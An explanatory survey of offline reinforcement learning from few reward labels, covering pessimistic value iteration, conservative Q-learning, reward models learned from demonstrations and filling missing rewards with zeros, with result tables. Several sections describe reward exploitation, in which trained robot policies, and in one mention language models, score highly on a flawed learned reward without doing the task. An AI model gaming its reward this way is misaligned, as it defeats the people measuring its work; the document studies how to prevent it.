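# Learning reward functions from few labels with pessimistic reward estimates in offline reinforcement learning

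## Offline reinforcement learning and why a fitted reward gets exploited

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot's control program, to make a series of decisions by assigning a numerical reward to each step. Normally the agent learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns only from a fixed set of recorded data, which suits fields like robotics and medicine, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. The standard algorithms need a reward for every recorded step, but many datasets have rewards for only a small fraction of their steps, often because a person has to watch the recording and judge it.

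*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) describes such an archive at DeepMind. One of its datasets held 37,900 episodes, about 193 hours, of a robot arm handling coloured objects. Human operators, half-trained policies and a script that moved the gripper at random produced the episodes. People scored 894 episodes for the task of lifting a green object and 1,201 for stacking green on red, or 2 to 3 per cent of the dataset for each task. The team fitted a reward model, a function that predicts the reward of any situation, to the scored episodes. They used it to fill in rewards for the rest and trained policies on the whole dataset. In the easiest test condition, the robot lifted the object in 80 per cent of trials and stacked it in 60 per cent. Policies trained only on the episodes recorded for their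 own task almost never succeeded. Each condition had only ten starting positions, so the percentages are rough, but such a wide gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

In early rounds, the policies exploited high predicted rewards for behaviour nobody wanted, which the team call "delusions". The team ran the robot, had people score the episodes in which delusions appeared, refitted the reward model and trained again, typically two or three times per task. An offline learner cannot do this because it cannot collect new episodes beyond the archive.

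The problem is therefore how to use the unscored recordings without letting the reward model's mistakes determine the agent's behaviour. A much-studied answer is pessimism, which means estimating the reward and then deliberately lowering the estimate wherever the labels leave it uncertain. Under certain conditions on the data, the resulting policy is provably close to the best one, and researchers have tried the idea on robots, brain stimulation and language models. However, an estimate that is too low can keep the agent from learning good behaviour, and where the reward model is confident but wrong, its estimate is not lowered. On some datasets, offline agents do well even with plainly wrong rewards, so it is unclear whether lowering the estimate is necessary at all.

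### States, actions and returns

The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) explains the standard vocabulary in full. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as a robot's camera images and joint positions. An action is what the agent does in that state. The dynamics give the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. A transition is one recorded step, consisting of a state, an action and the next state, with or without a reward. A trajectory is a sequence of transitions. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state.

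Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards counting for less:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward at step $t$, and $H$ is the last step. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. A learned policy's suboptimality is how far its return falls below that of the best policy.

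Most of the algorithms below use a Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, which is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following a given policy afterwards. If we know the Q-function of the best policy, we can act optimally by taking the highest-valued action in each state. Q-learning estimates this function by repeatedly moving $Q(s,a)$ towards $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the action with the highest estimated value in the next state. The maximum causes many of the problems discussed below.

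### What the data cover

A policy that improves on the recorded behaviour must at some point act differently from it. Its training then relies on estimates of what would happen if it did, which the algorithm fitted to one distribution of states and actions and now applies to another. This mismatch is usually called distribution shift.

The damage can build up over time, as Levine and colleagues show for imitation learning. Suppose a policy learns from recordings with the correct action marked in every state, and errs at a rate $\epsilon$ on states like those in the recordings. One error can carry it into unfamiliar states, where its error rate is no longer bounded. Over $H$ steps, the best general bound on its total number of errors grows as $H^2\epsilon$. If the learner could also visit the new states and get the correct actions there, the bound would grow only as $H\epsilon$. With 200 steps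 and an error rate of one in a thousand, the two bounds are 40 and 0.2 errors, ignoring constant factors.

How far a dataset protects against this depends on its coverage, meaning how well it represents the states and actions that a given policy would visit. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning*, state two versions of the condition. Write $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ for the discounted share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends on a state and action, and $d_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a)$ for the share of the dataset that the same pair makes up. Full coverage requires the ratio of the two to stay finite for every policy:

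$$\sup_{\pi,s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a)}<\infty$$

Partial coverage requires it only for the best policy, $\pi^*$:

$$\sup_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a)}<\infty$$

An archive of skilled demonstrations may satisfy partial coverage but fall far short of full coverage. It shows what a good policy does with the green block but has no recording of the arm sweeping the block off the table. The size of the ratio also matters, not only whether it is finite. If a state-action pair's share of the best policy's time is a thousand times its share of the dataset, the pair is formally covered, but the estimate there is still poor.

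Ordinary Q-learning needs data covering all states and actions, including bad actions that the best policy never takes, such as sweeping the block off the table. Without data on a bad action, Q-learning may overestimate its value, and optimisation favours actions whose values are overestimated.

### How optimisation selects errors

Suppose an agent chooses among 100 equally good actions, using reward estimates with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 0.1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest exceeds the true reward by about 0.25 on average, because it is the one with the largest positive error. With 1,000 actions, the excess grows to about 0.32.

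Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) analyse a decision of this kind in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* and call the effect spurious correlation. The same data determine both the errors and the choice of action, so the two are not independent. In their model, each observed reward has noise with standard deviation 1, so the average of $N$ observations has an error with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{N}$. An error of 0.1 therefore corresponds to 100 labels per action, which is a generous number.

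Uneven data make the problem worse, because a bad action with few labels can appear to be the best one. Suppose that, in the same example, 99 of the actions keep their 100 labels each, while the last action has only one label and is truly worse than the others by 0.5. The error in its estimated reward now has a standard deviation of 1. In about 23 per cent of datasets, that estimate is still the highest, and the learner picks the one bad action almost entirely because its reward was poorly measured.

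The errors also spread over many steps. In Q-learning, an inflated value for one action raises the target for every state that leads to it, and the policy shifts towards the inflated action. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that ordinary reinforcement learning corrects such errors by trying the action and observing its actual value. An offline learner can't try the action, so the error stays.

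Training a policy on a fitted reward also selects for errors, because a policy that scores well through the reward model's errors is treated as a good one. This is called reward exploitation, reward hacking or overoptimisation, and it doesn't require any intent from the agent. It also occurs in language model training, when answers score higher and higher on the reward model without getting better. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained an agent on a nut-assembly task using rewards from a general vision-language model. The predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task.

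Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a failure that is harder to notice. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer, using the general-purpose reward model from *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), which was trained on more than a million trajectories. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2 per cent, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1 per cent. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and left the rate of wrong-drawer failures about the same. On a physical robot, policies trained against the learned reward opened the wrong drawer in 24 per cent of trials, up from 8 per cent.

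This reward model would have passed the usual check, since it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was 54 per cent, barely above chance. Most other failures made hardly any progress and scored low, which raised the overall figure. Training the policy replaced those failures with both successes and wrong-drawer openings. Luo and colleagues let the policy practise in simulation, so this is evidence about learned rewards, not about offline learning as such. An offline learner explores less and may find fewer such errors, but its designers have no chance to see them before deployment.

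### Subtracting the uncertainty

Pessimism changes which action looks best. In the example with one badly measured action, subtracting twice the standard deviation of each estimate's error lowers the estimates for the 99 well-measured actions by 0.2 each and the estimate for the badly measured one by 2. The badly measured action then ranks first in about 0.5 per cent of datasets, down from 23 per cent.

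Jin and colleagues turn this into an algorithm for decisions over many steps, called pessimistic value iteration. It starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step $h$, it estimates the immediate reward plus the value of what follows for every state and action, then subtracts an uncertainty term $\Gamma_h(s,a)$. It limits the result to the possible range and picks the action with the highest resulting value in each state. The term $\Gamma_h$ must be large enough that, with a stated probability, it exceeds the estimation error at every state, action and step simultaneously. Covering all of these at once requires a larger penalty. For 100 actions and 95 per cent confidence, a simple correction for the number of actions alone raises it from 2 standard deviations to about 3.3.

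When the requirement holds, the suboptimality of the learned policy is at most

$$2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_1(s_1,a_1)+\Gamma_2(s_2,a_2)+\dots+\Gamma_H(s_H,a_H)\big]$$

The expectation is over the path of the best policy, $\pi^*$, so uncertainty elsewhere does not affect the guarantee. This is because the penalised values are lower bounds, so the learned policy's true value is at least its penalised value. The algorithm picks the policy with the highest penalised value, so that value is at least as high as the best policy's penalised value. The best policy's penalised value is below its true value by at most twice the uncertainty along its path, because the original estimate may be too low by that uncertainty and the penalty then subtracts it again. A bad action is therefore no longer chosen because of a lucky overestimate, so its value does not need to be estimated accurately.

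So the data only need to cover the best policy's path. If they cover it well and the problem is linear in known features, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories, so four times as many trajectories halve it. Jin and colleagues also prove that in the linear setting no method can improve on this by more than factors that depend on the number of features and steps. If the data contain nothing of what the best policy does, $\Gamma_h$ is large along that path and the bound guarantees almost nothing.

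The weak point in practice is $\Gamma_h$, because the theorem assumes that this uncertainty term is large wherever the estimate is wrong. That assumption suits errors caused by random noise in a small set of labels, but it may not hold for the drawer error. A reward model that has never learned to distinguish the drawers can be wrong about both while its estimated uncertainty is low, and more labels of the same kind would not necessarily help.

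A provable $\Gamma_h$ is rarely available for large neural networks, and the two base algorithms that recur in experiments stay close to the data by other means. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method of Kumar and colleagues, adds a term to the training loss that lowers Q-values for actions the current policy favours and raises them for recorded actions. With enough weight on that term, the policy's estimated value is a lower bound on its true value. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* by Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), never evaluates unrecorded actions. It estimates each state's value with a kind of average over the recorded actions that gives extra weight to the better ones. The policy then learns to imitate recorded actions, giving the most weight to those whose Q-values most exceed the state's value.

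### The dynamics and the reward

IQL and CQL both guard against actions missing from the data, but they take the rewards in the dataset as given. If a reward model overestimates the reward for a transition in the data, IQL imitates that transition more strongly, and CQL has no way to mark the reward as doubtful. A learner with few labels must learn both how the world responds to actions and which outcomes are worth having, and guarding against errors about one does not guard against errors about the other.

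*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines reward hacking and model exploitation in the same way. A learned reward is hackable if two policies rank one way under it and the opposite way under the true reward. A learned dynamics model is exploitable if two policies rank one way under it and the opposite way under the true dynamics. One such pair is enough, so most imperfect models will meet the definition, which shows that harm is possible but not how large it would be.

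Unlabelled data can help a learner estimate the dynamics, but not the reward. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a robot that has to learn to cut an onion from a few scored attempts and many unscored recordings, some of them of cutting carrots. The robot can learn about knives, grip and how vegetables roll from the carrot recordings, but not what counts as a well-cut onion. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when a problem is linear in known features, the uncertainty of the fitted reward depends only on the labelled data. Their bound on suboptimality has one part that shrinks as either kind of data grows and another that shrinks only with more labels. They therefore subtract an uncertainty term from the fitted reward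 before running the base algorithm.

The division is less clear outside the linear setting. Zhu and colleagues point to methods that first learn a compact description of states from unlabelled data. A reward model built on a good description may well need fewer labels, but it still needs some. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) argue in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* that the bottleneck in learning from collected data often moves from gathering the data to obtaining rewards for it. In drug discovery, for example, a generative model can propose many candidates, but evaluating each one requires an expensive simulation or experiment. The paper derives a bound with the same two parts and concludes that, once the dataset is fixed, a labelling budget can reduce only the reward part.

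### Numerical rewards and preferences

Labels come in two kinds. A numerical label gives the reward for a transition or a moment in an episode. For example, Cabi and colleagues' annotators drew a curve below the video to show the robot's progress. A preference label records only which of two actions, trajectories or answers is better.

Numerical labels contain more information if people can supply them consistently, but often they cannot. Cabi and colleagues' annotators largely agreed on which moments of an episode were better than others but disagreed about the overall scale, so the team trained the reward model on rankings within each episode instead of on the values the annotators drew. Failed attempts are also hard to label with numbers. Liang and colleagues note that progress in an expert demonstration can be labelled as rising evenly from 0 to 1, while progress in a failed attempt may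 go up and down and has no obvious value at any given moment. People can still easily say that the demonstration was better than the failure. The team used such comparisons, generated without extra human labelling, to train on failures that had no reward labels.

To get from preferences to a reward model one needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two trajectories have total rewards $R(\tau_1)$ and $R(\tau_2)$, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

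$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)}+e^{R(\tau_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2))}}$$

If two sequences of actions have equal total reward, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. If the totals differ by 1, the sequence with the higher total is preferred with a probability of about 73 per cent, and if they differ by 3, about 95 per cent. Fitting the reward model means choosing the reward function that makes the recorded preferences most probable. The same formula applies to single actions or to a language model's answers to a prompt, with the reward of each option in place of the total.

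The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to both changes no probability, so no number of comparisons can determine the reward's absolute level, and a lower bound on the reward of one option by itself has no meaning. With preference labels, pessimism has to apply to the difference in reward between a policy and a fixed reference policy.

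## Filling in missing rewards by prediction or with zeros

Cabi and colleagues used their unscored episodes to train the policy but not to fit the reward model. In late 2020, the same DeepMind group published two papers that used them for both.

### Rewards from demonstrations

In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020), nobody scores anything. A person supplies some demonstrations of the task, and all other episodes stay unlabelled. The method, offline reinforced imitation learning (ORIL), trains a network $R(s)$ to output 1 on states from the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}_E$ and 0 on states from the unlabelled episodes $\mathcal{D}_U$, by minimising

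$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_E}\big[-\log R(s)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_U}\big[-\log(1-R(s))\big]$$

The network's output then serves as the reward for every recorded step, and an offline algorithm trains a policy on all the episodes.

Some unlabelled episodes are successes, and a network that minimised this loss perfectly would give them a reward of 0 as well. Żołna and colleagues corrected for this with a technique called positive-unlabelled learning. If a share $\eta$ of all states are successes, the loss on unlabelled states mixes the loss on failures with the loss on successes. The demonstrations provide an estimate of the success part, which can be subtracted:

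$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_E}\big[-\log R(s)\big]+\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_U}\big[-\log(1-R(s))\big]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_E}\big[-\log(1-R(s))\big]\Big)$$

The bracketed term estimates the loss on failures alone. The team set $\eta$ to 0.5 throughout, although only about a quarter of the robot-arm episodes succeeded, so the correction was rough. To keep the network from memorising the demonstrations, they randomly altered the camera images during training and fitted the reward on only half of the unlabelled episodes.

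The policy came from critic-regularised regression (CRR), a base algorithm close to imitation. CRR learns a Q-function from the filled-in rewards. It then imitates a recorded action only if that action has a higher Q-value than the action the current policy would take.

The main test used a simulated Jaco arm working from camera images. Each of four tasks had 8,000 episodes, of which 161 to 298 served as demonstrations. The true reward was 1 for each step in which the task was solved, and each episode lasted 400 steps. The table gives the average returns that Żołna and colleagues report. "Imitation" is the better of two versions, one trained on the demonstrations and one on all episodes. "Flat rewards" means a reward of 1 for every step of the demonstrations and 0 everywhere else, with no reward model.

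| Task | Imitation | Flat rewards | ORIL | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put into box | 180 | 302 | 305 | 325 |
| Insertion | 146 | 100 | 260 | 302 |
| Slide | 181 | 58 | 214 | 312 |
| Stack banana | 210 | 208 | 257 | 300 |

ORIL reached 69 to 94 per cent of the return that CRR achieved with true rewards. Flat rewards did almost as well on one task but fell below imitation on insertion and sliding, so the reward model's ability to detect success outside the demonstrations mattered on those tasks.

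ORIL was also fairly robust to low-quality data. For four other simulated tasks, the team doubled the dataset by adding episodes from low-performing policies. ORIL's score rose slightly on two tasks and fell by 13 and 27 per cent on the other two. The score from imitating all the episodes fell on all four, by 20 to 37 per cent.

### How accurate the reward model had to be

A month later, *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) compared two kinds of label on the same arm and tasks. An episode label marks a whole episode as successful, without showing when it succeeded. Time-step labels record at each moment whether the task is solved. Depending on the task, the team used 181 to 371 episodes with episode labels or 16 to 47 with time-step labels. Both kinds came from the simulator's true rewards, so they had none of the disagreements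 that human annotators produce.

For episode labels, the team used the fact that success comes late in a demonstration. Their time-guided reward assigns 0 to every demonstration step before a chosen time $t_0$ and 1 to every step after it. Unlabelled episodes get 0 throughout. The team trained a classifier on these provisional labels. To refine it, they split the data in half, trained a classifier on each half, used it to relabel the other half, and repeated the process several times. Policies trained on the refined reward were among the best on all four tasks. On several, they performed nearly as well as policies trained on true rewards, whereas plain imitation reached only a third to two thirds of that level.

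With time-step labels, a reward model fitted only to the labelled episodes was unreliable, and on some tasks the resulting policy did no better than imitation. Training the reward model on the unlabelled episodes as well, with a provisional label of 0 at every step, produced policies that did nearly as well as policies trained with true rewards. Fitting to labelled episodes alone seldom gave results this good, even with eight times as many of them.

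A likely reason is that the labelled episodes were all successes, so training did not penalize the reward model for assigning high rewards to failures. The provisional zeros lower the predicted reward for states that don't resemble a labelled success. This is a simple form of pessimism, although it comes from the choice of training labels rather than an estimate of uncertainty.

The reward models did not have to be very accurate. Konyushkova and colleagues measured how well each model identified the time steps in which the task was solved, and compared this score with the return of the policy trained with that model. Policies trained with very high-scoring models were reliably good. Lower scores did not predict policy quality well, and on insertion some low-scoring models still produced useful policies.

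However, the team labelled another 59 to 101 episodes per task to choose between reward models and settings, including $t_0$. That is more than the 16 to 47 episodes used to fit the reward from time-step labels. It also means that the method for episode labels relied on some time-step labels.

Some base algorithms tolerated more reward error than others. With a learned reward, CRR performed about as well as it did with true rewards, while another algorithm, D4PG, failed on all four tasks. Cabi and colleagues had used D4PG on their robots, but they corrected the reward between rounds. Konyushkova and colleagues suggest that CRR is more robust because rewards affect only its Q-function, while its policy learns by imitating recorded actions. A wrong reward can make CRR imitate a bad recorded action, but the policy still stays close to what the robot did.

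### Zeros without a reward model

Yu and colleagues used no reward model. Their method, unlabelled data sharing (UDS), keeps the recorded rewards on labelled transitions and gives every unlabelled transition the lowest reward possible in the task, which is 0 after rescaling. UDS differs from the flat rewards in the ORIL experiments, which give every step of a demonstration a reward of 1.

UDS would therefore give an unlabelled recording of a perfectly cut onion a reward of 0. It can work even so, partly because a transition with zero reward can still have a high Q-value, since Q-learning adds the discounted value of the next state. Suppose an unlabelled recording passes through a state from which a labelled demonstration reaches the goal. Q-learning then propagates the value of reaching the goal backwards along the unlabelled path, and the agent can learn a route that no labelled episode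 contains.

Yu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the return of the learned policy $\pi$. It compares $\pi$ with the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$, meaning the average policy that produced the labelled and unlabelled data combined. With high probability,

$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;J(\pi_\beta)-\text{reward bias}-\text{sampling error}+\text{improvement}$$

**Reward bias.** Let $f(s,a)$ be the fraction of the records of a state-action pair that have labels. If a pair with a true reward of 1 appears 10 times with a label and 90 times without, its average reward in the combined data is 0.1. In general, the average is too low by $(1-f)\,r$. With $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ again standing for the share of its time that a policy spends on a pair, the reward bias is

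$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(d^{\pi_\beta}(s,a)-d^{\pi}(s,a)\big)\,\big(1-f(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a)$$

Filling in missing rewards with zeros underestimates the returns of both policies. This sum is the underestimate for the behaviour policy minus the underestimate for the learned policy. If the learned policy's underestimate is larger, the sum is negative and the guarantee improves.

**Sampling error.** This term comes from learning the dynamics from a limited number of transitions. It is of order

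$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\left[\sqrt{\frac{D(\pi,\pi_\beta)(s)}{|\mathcal{D}(s)|}}\right]$$

where $D(\pi,\pi_\beta)(s)$ measures how far the learned policy departs from the behaviour policy in state $s$, and $|\mathcal{D}(s)|$ is the number of times the state appears in the combined data. Unlabelled data increase that number, whatever reward they carry.

**Improvement.** The base algorithm maximises estimated return minus a penalty for departing from the data, $\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}D(\pi,\pi_\beta)$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero for the behaviour policy, so the learned policy's estimated return must exceed the behaviour policy's by at least the learned policy's penalty. This amount is the improvement term.

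The guarantee is weaker than the one Jin and colleagues proved for pessimistic value iteration, because it compares the learned policy with the recorded behaviour $\pi_\beta$ rather than with the best policy. A million transitions of poor behaviour lower $J(\pi_\beta)$, and so lower the baseline for the comparison. The proof also assumes that every state-action pair appears in the data.

Yu and colleagues use the bound to identify cases in which zeros should do little harm. If the labelled data are a random sample of the whole, $f$ is the same everywhere, so the zeros scale all rewards down by the same factor and do not change which policy is best. If the unlabelled recordings are poor, their true rewards are low and zero is nearly correct. If the unlabelled recordings are good, zero is badly wrong, but the behaviour policy is better and an algorithm that stays close to it benefits.

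Long tasks are another favourable case. Reward bias grows in proportion to $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ and sampling error in proportion to $H^2$, so more data can be worth some bias. But to remove one factor of $H$ from the sampling error, the combined data must be on the order of $H^2$ times as large as the labelled data, or about 10,000 times at $\gamma=0.99$, ignoring constants. In the main experiments it was about 100 times as large, which would cut the sampling error about tenfold if the extra data covered the same states.

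### Why underestimates do less harm

The same bound suggests why zeros might work better than predicted rewards. For any way of filling in rewards, let $\Delta r(s,a)$ be the true reward minus the reward used in training. The reward bias is then

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(d^{\pi_\beta}(s,a)-d^{\pi}(s,a)\big)\,\Delta r(s,a)$$

Filling in missing rewards with zeros never makes $\Delta r$ negative, because zero is the lowest possible reward. A predictor makes $\Delta r$ negative wherever it overestimates the true reward.

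Suppose $\gamma=0.99$, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an action accounts for 10 per cent of the data but 30 per cent of the learned policy's time. The data's share minus the policy's share is $-0.2$. If the action's true reward is 0 and the predictor assigns 0.5, the true reward minus the assigned reward is $-0.5$. The product is $(-0.2)\times(-0.5)=0.1$, and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives a reward bias of 10, where the highest possible return is 100. If the true reward is instead 0.5 and the training data give it 0, the product is $(-0.2)\times 0.5=-0.1$, and the guarantee rises by 10 because the policy is better than it appeared in training.

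Reward exploitation makes the harmful combination likely, because it draws the policy towards the overestimated actions. Zeros contain no overestimates to exploit.

Zeros cause harm when the policy takes a well-rewarded action less often than it appears in the data, and the zero reward can itself drive the policy away from that action. The reward bias can be large if the only good behaviour is in the unlabelled recordings. The argument for zeros also does not apply to all predictors, because an accurate one makes only small errors in either direction. Yu and colleagues offer the argument as intuition for their results and do not prove that zeros are better.

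### Mazes, doors and drawers

Yu and colleagues tested UDS with CQL as the base algorithm and compared it with training on the labelled data alone and with a reward predictor fitted by ordinary supervised learning. They also tried two methods that learn classifiers from examples of success, which mostly did worse. They did not test ORIL or the time-guided reward, so their results do not show that zeros are better than the most careful forms of prediction.

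The largest difference appeared in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must walk through a maze and gets a reward only at the goal. The labelled data were 10 expert demonstrations (about 10,000 transitions), and the unlabelled data were about a million transitions. In the medium maze, UDS scored 82.7 out of 100, training on the labelled data alone scored 17.2, and reward prediction scored 0.0. In the large maze, the scores were 33.1, 0.7 and 0.0.

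In the unlabelled AntMaze recordings, though, the robot was walking to places other than the test goal, so zero was the right reward for nearly all of them. In the medium maze, UDS did about as well as training with true rewards, which scored 83.1. The result shows how useful unlabelled data can be for learning the dynamics, and how badly a predictor can fail when it has few labels. But because few of the zeros were wrong, it provides little evidence about whether wrong zeros are harmless.

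Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, is a better test of that. The arm faces a door and a drawer, and its four tasks are to open or close each one. Recordings made for one task serve as unlabelled data for the other three. Door opening and drawer closing had 152,000 labelled transitions each, while door closing and drawer opening had only 2,000, all from an expert. The first column of the table shows how much of the unlabelled data succeeded at the task and was therefore wrongly given a reward of zero. The other columns give success rates in per cent, averaged over six training runs.

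| Task | Unlabelled data that succeeded | Labelled data only | Prediction | Zeros (UDS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door opening | 47.4 | 14.5 | 0.0 | 51.9 |
| Door closing | 99.2 | 4.0 | 99.3 | 12.3 |
| Drawer opening | 0.1 | 16.0 | 13.3 | 61.8 |
| Drawer closing | 91.6 | 99.0 | 50.3 | 99.6 |
| Average | 59.5 | 33.4 | 41.0 | 56.4 |

Filling in zeros did best on average but failed at closing the door. The door starts out closed in the other three tasks, so almost every unlabelled recording counted as a success at closing it, yet UDS gave them all a reward of 0. A predictor only had to learn that the reward was nearly always 1. It reached 99.3 per cent, but correct rewards do not fully explain this, because adding the same recordings with their true rewards reached only 48.3 per cent.

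Yu and colleagues point out that about 60 per cent of the unlabelled data were successful, and conclude that zeros can work even when most of them are wrong. The individual tasks support this less well than the average does. For drawer closing, the labelled data alone were sufficient. For drawer opening, almost all the zeros were correct, and for door closing, the method failed. In the remaining task, door opening, success rose from 14.5 to 51.9 per cent even though about half the zeros were wrong.

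Another experiment gives stronger support. The team filtered the unlabelled recordings so that a fixed share of them were successful, and still gave all of them zero rewards. When 5 per cent were successful, the policy never opened the door. It succeeded in 57.3 per cent of trials when the share was 50 per cent, and in 73.3 per cent when it was 90 per cent, even though far more of the zeros were wrong. Filtering also changes the amount of data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the share of successes, but the result fits other evidence that offline agents can do well with wrong rewards if the recorded behaviour is good.

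### Giving more weight to useful transitions

One way to reduce the reward bias is to change how much each unlabelled transition counts in training while keeping its reward at 0. Yu and colleagues first work out which mixture of data would minimise the reward bias alone. Each state-action pair's share of the mixture should be proportional to

$$\sqrt{d_L(s,a)\,d^{\pi}(s,a)}$$

where $d_L$ is the pair's share of the labelled data. A pair that makes up 4 per cent of the labelled data and 1 per cent of the policy's time gets a weight proportional to 2 per cent. A pair that never appears in the labelled data gets none.

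This ignores the sampling error, which favours keeping more data. When they include it, the best mixture $p$ minimises

$$\sum_{s,a}\left(C_1\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\sqrt{p(s,a)}}+C_2\,d_L(s,a)\,\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{p(s,a)}\right)$$

The $C_1$ term comes from sampling error and the $C_2$ term from reward bias. Both constants depend on the sizes of the two datasets. Both terms shrink when $p$ is large for the pairs that the policy visits often, so the training data should resemble the learned policy's behavior.

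Computing this mixture requires knowing how often the policy would visit each state, which is hard to estimate offline. The team instead borrowed a rule from *Conservative Data Sharing for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). That method, CDS, shares a transition between tasks if its Q-value for the new task, as estimated by a method like CQL, is high enough. It needed a reward function that could be computed for any transition, and replacing that function with zeros removes the requirement. In the combined method, CDS+UDS, an unlabelled transition gets the weight

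$$w(s,a)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\hat{Q}(s,a)-P_k}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $P_k$ is the $k$-th percentile of the Q-values in the labelled data, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weight changes. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A transition exactly at the threshold gets a weight of one half. The team set $k$ to 50 in most experiments and to 90 in Meta-World.

On Meta-World, the weights raised average success from 56.4 to 71.2 per cent, about the same as the 70.1 per cent CDS achieved with true rewards. In the large AntMaze, they raised the score from 33.1 to 47.1. On ten tasks in which a simulated arm picked up and placed objects using camera images, average success was 60.8 per cent with labelled data alone, 67.3 with zeros and 75.0 with weighted zeros. The team did not test prediction on those tasks.

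Door closing improved from 12.3 to 54.0 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval was plus or minus 42.5 points, so the weights did not make door closing reliable. One weakness is that the weights depend on Q-values trained on the same zeros, so a good recording that never comes near a labelled reward will have a low Q-value and therefore a low weight.

### When zeros help and when they hurt

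From the bound, Yu and colleagues predict how UDS will do when labelled data are few and narrow and unlabelled data are plentiful:

- Zeros should help if the labelled data are expert and the unlabelled data are worse but cover more situations.
- They should help if both are expert and have the same distribution.
- They should help if the labelled data are poor and the unlabelled data are good.
- They should hurt if the labelled data are of medium quality and the unlabelled data are no better, even if these cover more situations.

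They tested this on hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns rewards throughout an episode for hopping forward. Each test used 10,000 labelled transitions and about a million unlabelled ones, collected by an expert, medium or random policy. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. Scores are averages over ten training runs.

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Zeros (UDS) | Weighted zeros (CDS+UDS) | True rewards |
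|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

Most of the results fit the predictions. The gains were largest where the unlabelled data were much better than the labelled data, even though the zeros were then furthest from the true rewards. CQL penalises departures from recorded actions, so with a million expert transitions it can probably do well by staying close to the expert's actions.

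Expert labelled data with medium unlabelled data are an exception. Yu and colleagues expected setting the missing rewards to zero to help there, but the score fell from 77.1 to 64.8. The zeros did not cause the drop, since adding the same data with true rewards gave almost the same score, 64.6.

With medium labelled data and random unlabelled data, the zeros did hurt performance. True rewards raised the score from 28.7 to 38.9, while zeros lowered it to 9.9. Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to the random recordings being poor and adding little coverage, but the gain with true rewards suggests that the recordings contained something useful. Weighting the zeros raised the score back to 33.2.

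The amount of unlabelled data also matters. With random labelled data and 10,000 unlabelled expert transitions, UDS scored 10.0, compared with 71.9 using true rewards. It scored 81.8 with 100,000 unlabelled transitions and 97.0 with a million. The weights made almost no difference with 10,000 transitions, where CDS+UDS scored 10.1.

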